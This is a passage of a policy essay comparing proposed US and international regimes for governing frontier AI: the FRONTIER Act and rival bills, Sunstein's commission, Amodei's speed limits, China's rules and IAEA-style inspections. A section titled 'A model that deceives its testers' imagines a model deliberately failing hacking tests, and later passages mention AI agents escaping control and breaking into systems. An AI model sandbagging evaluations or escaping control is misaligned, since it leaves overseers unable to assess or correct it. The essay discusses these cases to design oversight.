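| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | commerce secretary | suspend development, release or internal use in an emergency |
| Trahan's revision (November 2026) | Office of AI Security, Commerce Department | corrective orders |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Energy Department | bar release unless the developer takes part in testing |
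| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Department of Homeland Security | order a shutdown |
| Sunstein's commission (2026) | five commissioners | emergency orders, possibly licences |
| ControlAI's agency | a licensing agency | refuse a licence |

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, whose 2023 framework would have created a licensing body, introduced a narrower bill in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme in the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and can handle secrets. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and would pay at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without taking part. A model wouldn't have to pass the tests to be released. The department would use the programme's findings to propose a permanent system to Congress.

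This is close to the research agency that Kurtz recommended, except that developers couldn't refuse to cooperate. It would be a good way to learn how to judge dangerous models, but Congress would have to pass a second law before anyone could act on a bad result.

The AI Kill Switch Act has the opposite emphasis. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm". Its bipartisan sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face. The department would need reliable information to use this power well, and the events of June showed how easily officials can misjudge a single report.

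Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework for catastrophic AI risks in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which appears to be Cantwell's proposal, would have government scientists and security agencies sort models into hazard levels within six months. Each level would have its own safeguards, as in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, much as bank examiners and nuclear inspectors do. Hazard levels would give examiners a more definite standard than whether benefits outweigh risks, but someone would still have to decide which abilities belong in each level.

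More recently, another House group announced the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Sara Jacobs's office, 2026). The act is still an outline, so its sponsors haven't settled the kind of legal wording on which so much of the FRONTIER Act depends.

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, goes furthest by proposing a licensing agency. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, would require separate licences for training powerful models, running large data centres and putting a model to new uses. This is the closest of these designs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and, as under Khanna's proposal, the regulator would have difficulty deciding when a model is safe enough.

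### Sunstein's commission and the removal ruling

Under President Obama, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) argues that the United States needs a new agency immediately because of the present risks of AI and growing public concern. He prefers five commissioners to a single head because a group deliberates more and brings in more points of view.

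The commission would investigate companies, require regular reports, write rules after weighing their costs and benefits, and impose fines. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. It might have to publish a report on the dangers within 90 days of its creation. Sunstein is undecided whether the commission should license models or take its funding from AI companies, and he calls the whole list tentative.

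He would also like the commission to be independent, to reduce political pressure on its decisions, but he sees a legal obstacle. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal unless they had neglected their duties or behaved badly. Congress gave similar protection to many later agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without accusing her of neglect or bad behavior.

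In the resulting case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court held that Congress generally can't stop a president from dismissing the heads of agencies that carry out the law. Sunstein writes that the idea of independent agencies is now on the "constitutional garbage heap", except for the Federal Reserve and possibly a few others. He thinks Congress probably couldn't make an AI commission independent, but he doesn't rule it out.

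An agency modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would therefore lack one of the original's main protections. Trump had already dismissed a nuclear commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. If an AI commission refused to clear a model the president wanted released, the president could dismiss commissioners until the rest agreed. Sunstein suggests a president could publicly promise not to do this. Nobody could enforce the promise, but breaking it would at least attract attention.

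Political control could help if a president overruled a commission that had become too close to the industry or too slow to act. But political pressure will more often favour release, because the benefits of releasing a model come before the next election, while most of the danger may come later.

Congress can still make interference harder to hide. It could require commissioners to publish their reasons, protect expert staff from dismissal where the law allows, and let courts strike down decisions that ignore the evidence. The Senate could also refuse to confirm replacements.

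The FRONTIER Act relies on written reasons, notice to Congress and court review rather than on the independence of the commerce secretary, who serves at the president's pleasure. But these protections apply only when the secretary suspends a model. If an auditor warned of an imminent catastrophe and the secretary did nothing, the bill wouldn't require an explanation. It therefore guards much better against unnecessary suspensions than against a failure to act, which is the worse mistake when the danger is extinction. Congress could fix this by requiring the secretary to tell it within days why a warning didn't lead to an order.

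### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's chief executive has also told Congress what he thinks a law should contain. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles:

- developers must assess the risks of their models;
- outsiders must test the models and audit the companies;
- independent evaluators must work inside the companies, with much the same access as employees;
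- speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that build still better ones;
- government and industry must control the pace of frontier development.

The July bill covers much of the first two. The fourth is the most important addition for existential risk, because a developer might lose control of a process that moves faster than people can check it. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much more capable model help build the next one. He also wants the government to be able to block risky training, but opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

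Even a short wait between models could matter. Suppose a model takes 180 days to build its successor, and each new model works twice as fast as the last. Ten generations would then take just under a year, with the final one taking less than nine hours. If each new model had to wait 75 days before starting on its successor, the same ten generations would take almost three years. The wait makes little difference at first, but a great deal in later generations, when development would otherwise move too fast for people to follow.

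The rule would be hard to write because a developer could avoid it by making many small improvements, none of which counted as "much more capable". Officials would also need to know how a company uses its models internally, which is one reason to place evaluators inside the company. The wait would be of little use unless officials studied the new model during it.

Anthropic has taken some of these steps on its own, including delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project (December 2026), in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. One company can't slow the field by much, which is a good reason to want a law.

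### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Anthropic is one of the companies a law would regulate, and it could benefit from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

The cost of the FRONTIER Act's audits doesn't fit this theory well. The continuous assessments apply only to companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. If the assessments cost such a company $50 million a year, they would add at most 1.5% to its spending. The simpler yearly audit applies to companies that have spent at least $1 billion over three years, or about $333 million a year, so an audit costing $5 million would also add at most 1.5%. A competitor below that threshold would pay for neither. Leading companies would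 also have little reason to want a speed limit if it gave companies a few months behind a chance to catch up. They would keep their lead, however, if every company had to wait equally after each advance. Congress could reduce that advantage by applying the wait only to models well ahead of anything already in use.

The charge is more convincing when applied to who designs the tests. Companies will inevitably help write the standards, and if they also choose their own auditors, they could influence both the tests and the people who administer them.

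Critics suspect Anthropic of wanting to escape state law as well, but its published position is more limited. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that preemption should be "surgical" and leave states free to deal with matters such as child safety. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks Congress should displace state safety laws only if the federal rules are at least as strict. That condition is sensible, but a secretary could decline to enforce even a strict federal law. The condition would be safer if the state laws came back into force whenever federal enforcement lapsed.

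### A model that deceives its testers

Suppose a very large developer uses an unreleased model for its own research. The model does badly on hacking tests, but engineers notice that it easily solves similar problems in its daily work. They suspect it is failing the tests on purpose.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer must report deception that gets around its controls or monitoring and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The bill excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but these tests were designed to measure hacking, so that exception probably wouldn't apply. The developer would still decide whether the evidence was strong enough to report. If it decided it was, it would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. If it dismissed the results as noise, the department might not find out until the next quarterly summary or until the auditor noticed. An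 engineer who disagreed with the company would have no new protection for telling the government.

Once the department knew, it could order a special assessment. Unlike New York's office or the British institute, the secretary could also suspend internal use of the model, for up to 45 days, while experts investigated. This may be the best use of the provisional order, but the developer would argue that suspicious test scores aren't an imminent catastrophe. A corrective order under Trahan's revision might be easier to justify, since it could require better monitoring without shutting the model down.

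The other designs would give different results.

- Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could demand the model and test it. It couldn't stop the developer from using the model internally, because the ban applies only to release.
- The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act if somebody told it about the problem and it judged the model capable of catastrophic harm.
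- Examiners inside the company, as in Amodei's plan and the hazard-level framework, would have the best chance of hearing the engineers' suspicions directly. They would need a quick way to alert someone with the power to act.
- Sunstein's commission could investigate and issue an emergency order, though the president could dismiss the commissioners who voted for it.
- ControlAI's agency could have refused permission for the training in the first place, but the deception would have been hard to predict at that stage.

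The best design would combine evaluators inside the company, a duty to report suspicions as well as proven incidents, and a public official who can briefly suspend internal use. The July bill already gives an official this power. Its reporting rules are weaker, because a model that deceives its testers may also produce misleading evidence that its developer relies on.

### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act has six sponsors and no recorded progress since 23 July, when the House sent it to two committees. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might soon introduce a safety bill of their own. Any bill that the present Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

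Democrats will control both chambers from January. That should help Trahan's revision, and Cantwell is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. The Trump administration has ruled out formal licensing, so ControlAI's agency has little chance before 2029. An emergency power is more plausible, because the administration has already used one without clear legal authority.

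The White House wants to override state AI laws and many Democrats want a federal regulator, so the two sides may try to trade one for the other. The effect on existential risk would depend on the kind of regulator the states' laws were traded for. An office with expert staff, access to internal models and the power to suspend them would reduce the risk more than the reporting rules in California and New York do, but an under secretary without a budget might not.

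## An international authority and the problem of other countries

None of the bills before Congress could shut down a model running in Beijing. This limit matters more for AI than for most technologies, where a country that regulates badly suffers most of the consequences itself. Extinction caused by AI would reach everyone, wherever it started. If American rules slow only the companies that obey them, less careful foreign developers may take the lead, and a new American regulator could increase existential risk.

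### When caution at home adds danger abroad

Suppose American developers have an 8% chance of causing extinction and foreign developers, independently, have a 4% chance. The chance that humanity survives both is 0.92 × 0.96, or 88.3%. An authority that halves the American risk raises this to 92.2% if nothing changes abroad. But if foreign developers respond by racing ahead and their risk doubles to 8%, the chance of survival falls back to 88.3%, the same as without the authority.

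Displacement therefore has to be large to cancel the benefit, at least while most of the risk comes from the United States. If the risk were instead 4% in the United States and 8% abroad, halving the American risk would increase the total risk when the foreign risk rose from 8% to just under 10%.

How much a delay reduces a developer's lead also depends on the kind of delay. A developer that has to postpone a release can keep learning from the model, so Anthropic lost customers because of the 18-day suspension of Fable, but probably not much of its lead. Limits on training or internal use would reduce the lead directly. Security rules could even increase it by making models harder to copy. American companies have accused Chinese competitors of training models on American models' answers, and a thief who copied a model's weights could eliminate a lead almost immediately.

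### How close China is

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Amodei's proposed speed limit could erase that lead if only American developers followed it. If they waited 75 days after each major advance, two waits would use up five of the seven months, and a third would end the lead.

That is probably too pessimistic, because it is easier to follow than to lead. Chinese developers learn from American models and published research, so slower American progress would slow them as well, though nobody knows by how much.

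They also depend on chips that the United States can partly control. Nvidia designs the best ones in California, and a Taiwanese company makes them with machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, can build. Washington has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters they studied, and China about 15%.

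Chinese companies have got around the restrictions by renting chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for data centres that supply them with significant computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times (November 2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to that computing power entirely.

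The United States therefore has more room for caution than the objection implies, but the same controls make an agreement harder to reach. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the new rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that their disputes over AI chips remained unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the improvement in relations. The controls also give China a strong reason to make its own chips, which foreign inspectors would find much harder to count.

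### China's own rules

On paper, China regulates AI releases more strictly than the United States does, although people who make the displacement argument often assume that Chinese developers face no rules. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. In practice, the company can't launch the service until officials have registered it. They had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

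The tests mostly cover risks other than existential ones. The main categories in a 2024 technical standard are violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial offences, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers. The standard requires companies to write at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. A model capable of escaping its developer's control could easily pass if it handled political questions correctly.

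The rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so they don't cover internal deployment. A government-backed safety framework published in September 2025 discusses loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, but it is voluntary.

This record weakens the displacement objection a little. Registration before release hasn't stopped Chinese companies from staying within months of the frontier. A regulator that already examines every major public model could also add tests for dangerous abilities fairly quickly if the government decided to. But nothing in the current rules would make a Chinese developer slow down to avoid extinction.

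### How nuclear inspections work

The usual model for an international AI authority is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must let the agency verify this through checks called safeguards, which work like an audit.

1. The country sets up a national system to keep track of its nuclear material and declares to the IAEA what it has and where.
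2. Inspectors visit the declared sites, measure the material, put seals on containers and install cameras.
3. They compare the results with the country's accounts.
4. If something doesn't add up, they ask for an explanation and can request a special inspection elsewhere.
5. If the agency's board, which has 35 member countries, finds that the country has broken its agreement, it reports the case to the UN Security Council.

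The comparison in the third step is simple arithmetic:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts with 1,000 kg, receives 200 kg, ships 150 kg and has 1,040 kg left is missing 10 kg. The IAEA considers 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, roughly enough for a bomb. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% could hide 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. This is one reason the agency also uses seals and cameras.

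The IAEA can't punish anyone. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, and any of its five permanent members can veto that. A country can also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice.

### What inspectors found in Iraq and North Korea

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared and found nothing wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings at a research centre the inspectors were visiting. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere, and they uncovered the programme within months. Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of one team as it photographed trucks carrying equipment away.

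The agency responded in 1997 with a stronger type of agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and take environmental samples. Countries can choose whether to sign it.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and reported on 7 March 2003 that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. They were right, but the United States invaded less than two weeks later.

Inspectors quickly caught North Korea's first lie. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but chemical traces showed that it had separated plutonium several times. When North Korea refused a special inspection, the IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council in April 1993, and the Council only urged the country to cooperate. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme from 1994 until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then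 expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and tested a bomb in October 2006. The inspectors had never found its uranium enrichment plant, which it chose to show to a visiting American scientist in 2010.

Good inspections gave thirteen years' warning, and governments failed to act on it. An AI agency might have only months of warning. It would also face a worse veto problem, because the two countries that build the most capable models are both permanent members of the Security Council.

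The Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspection rules would be an even bigger obstacle, because they require inspections only of countries without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers the treaty recognises, including the United States and China, accept inspections of some civilian sites voluntarily. An AI agency on the same terms could not require inspections in those two countries, which matter most. The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer model, since each side let the other inspect its missile bases, but they lasted only as long as both governments wanted them.

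### Uranium, chips and models

| | Enriched uranium | Large computing clusters | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How someone gets more | months of enrichment | buying or making chips | copying a file |
| Signs visible from outside | few, if the plant is small | large buildings, power lines, waste heat | none |
| Amount that matters | about 25 kg | falls as training becomes more efficient | one copy |

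Material accounting can reveal a theft of uranium because less uranium remains, but it cannot detect the copying of model weights, because the original stays untouched and nothing is missing from the inventory. A model with a trillion parameters can fit on a drive the size of a phone.

Large computing clusters are much easier to find than uranium centrifuge plants. Training a model with 10²⁶ calculations in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second. The chips would use roughly 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. A centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year can fit in a warehouse and uses little electricity, so AI may be easier to police than uranium in this respect.

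Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would take snapshots from a random selection of chips and check that the records accounted for them. If a country had a million registered chips and used 1,000 of them for a forbidden run, a check of 3,000 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

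This works only for chips that inspectors know about. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, though the true figure could be far lower or higher. An organisation that had all of them could have carried out almost five of these training runs at once.

A harder problem is that training keeps getting cheaper, an objection Narayanan and Kapoor raised to licensing. A bomb will always need about the same amount of uranium, but if the computation needed for a given AI ability fell by two-thirds a year, the 29,000 chips would fall to about 1,100 after three years and 120 after five. Developers could also spread a training run over many small sites.

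### Designs for an AI agency

OpenAI's leaders called for an agency of this kind in May 2023, a few days after Altman's Senate testimony. Their post *Governance of Superintelligence* said the world would probably need something like the IAEA for projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. The agency would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, restrict how they used their models and set security requirements. It would deal with existential risk, while individual countries would decide questions such as what an AI may say. The post suggested that companies first adopt the rules voluntarily and that countries then enforce them.

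ControlAI wants binding national rules much sooner. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning AI safety institutes into independent national regulators. Training a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations would require a licence, as would operating a data centre above 10¹⁷ calculations a second. Data-centre operators would have to track their hardware and identify their customers. Regulators could also prohibit certain abilities in models of any size, including improving other AI systems or breaking out of a restricted environment.

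The limit for data centres is so low that about 100 high-end chips of the kind sold in 2023 would exceed it, although a cluster that small would need more than three years to reach 10²⁵ calculations. ControlAI may have good reason to start with such a low limit, because efficiency gains could make clusters of that size dangerous within several years. But the rule would already cover many universities and ordinary businesses.

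ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* proposes a treaty in addition to the national regulators. An international commission would set limits on training, and a tribunal would settle disputes. Only one laboratory, run jointly by the member countries, could train models above a certain limit. This would end the race between members, since none of them could gain by training a larger model alone. It would also concentrate the world's most powerful AI in that laboratory, so a failure in its safety measures or governance would affect everyone.

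### Whether global control would fail or go too far

In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, written for the R Street Institute, Thierer (2023) rejected all such plans, calling control by a global regulator "both unwise and unlikely to work". He argued that many countries would never give up an ability that their adversaries were developing. He also worried that trying to force them could create dangers worse than AI, such as mass surveillance or hostility between nations. He pointed to a proposal that governments should consider air strikes on data centres.

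The history of nuclear weapons is some evidence against the first claim. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. South Africa dismantled the six it had built, and the IAEA confirmed this. But a country that stops at a certain level of AI gives up medicines and economic growth as well as military power, so it would need a much better reason to agree than a country giving up nuclear weapons.

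How much surveillance a treaty needs depends on how many chips a dangerous model needs. While the number is in the tens of thousands, inspectors can focus on a limited number of very large sites and would intrude on ordinary people no more than nuclear inspectors do. If it fell to 120 chips, inspectors would have to monitor a large share of the world's businesses. Thierer's objection is therefore weak against a treaty signed soon, but much stronger against one meant to prevent such models for decades.

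He recommended constant communication between governments, informal standards, and agreements among small groups of countries. Governments tried all three in the autumn of 2026.

### The diplomacy of autumn 2026

In September, after the summer's AI break-ins, a group of leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene countries when AI passed agreed thresholds. By 22 September, 21 countries and the European Commission had signed. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

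The Americans and Chinese were negotiating separately. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents, and kept chip controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Trump and Xi agreed to the alert system later that week in Washington. The summit still ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

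If escaped American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate. A prompt call from Washington over the alert channel could prevent that, as the hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis might have done if there had been a nuclear accident. The channel wouldn't make an escape less likely, and Washington can only warn Beijing of incidents it knows about.

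Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Before the meeting, he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models. Such an exchange could be the most useful result so far, because a treaty would need tests that both countries trust.

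Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November. In the text, published by the Government of the Netherlands as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, which is more than most laws require. But they promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text has no deadlines or penalties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, all Chinese developers, and the American and Chinese governments did not.

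Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Countries could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wanted more openness about near misses. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that participants proposed shared pools of AI chips for poorer countries.

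The chips could become part of a bargain like the nuclear one, in which countries accepted inspections partly in return for help with civilian technology. Such a bargain would have little appeal for the United States or China, which have their own chips. A year is also very short for a treaty. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it opened three and a half years later. The treaty that made inspections compulsory for most countries took effect only in 1970.

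### Building the national part first

A national authority can't replace an international one, because it has no power over laboratories in other countries. An American authority could come unusually close for a few years, since the US government can also restrict the chips that foreign developers need. Those years would be valuable mainly as time to reach an international agreement.

An agreement would in turn depend on national authorities. Nuclear safeguards start with a national system that accounts for the country's nuclear material, and the IAEA checks its figures. The United States has no such system for AI. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If China offered to exchange lists of large training runs, American officials would have to ask the companies for theirs and trust that the answers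 were complete. The alert channel has the same problem, because no federal law requires developers to report an escaped model. The FRONTIER Act's rules on incidents and internal use would supply much of what both arrangements need.

A badly designed authority could still make an international agreement harder to reach. If its job included preserving America's lead, other countries would have little reason to trust its figures. If it classified everything it learned, as the White House has done with its tests, it might have nothing it could show a foreign inspector. Strict limits on American developers alone could also give away a concession that negotiators might have traded for Chinese limits. Congress could avoid that by applying reporting and security rules immediately but delaying the strictest limits on training until China adopts similar ones that inspectors can check. The law would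 need an exception for models that are already dangerous, so that they could be shut down without waiting for China to agree.
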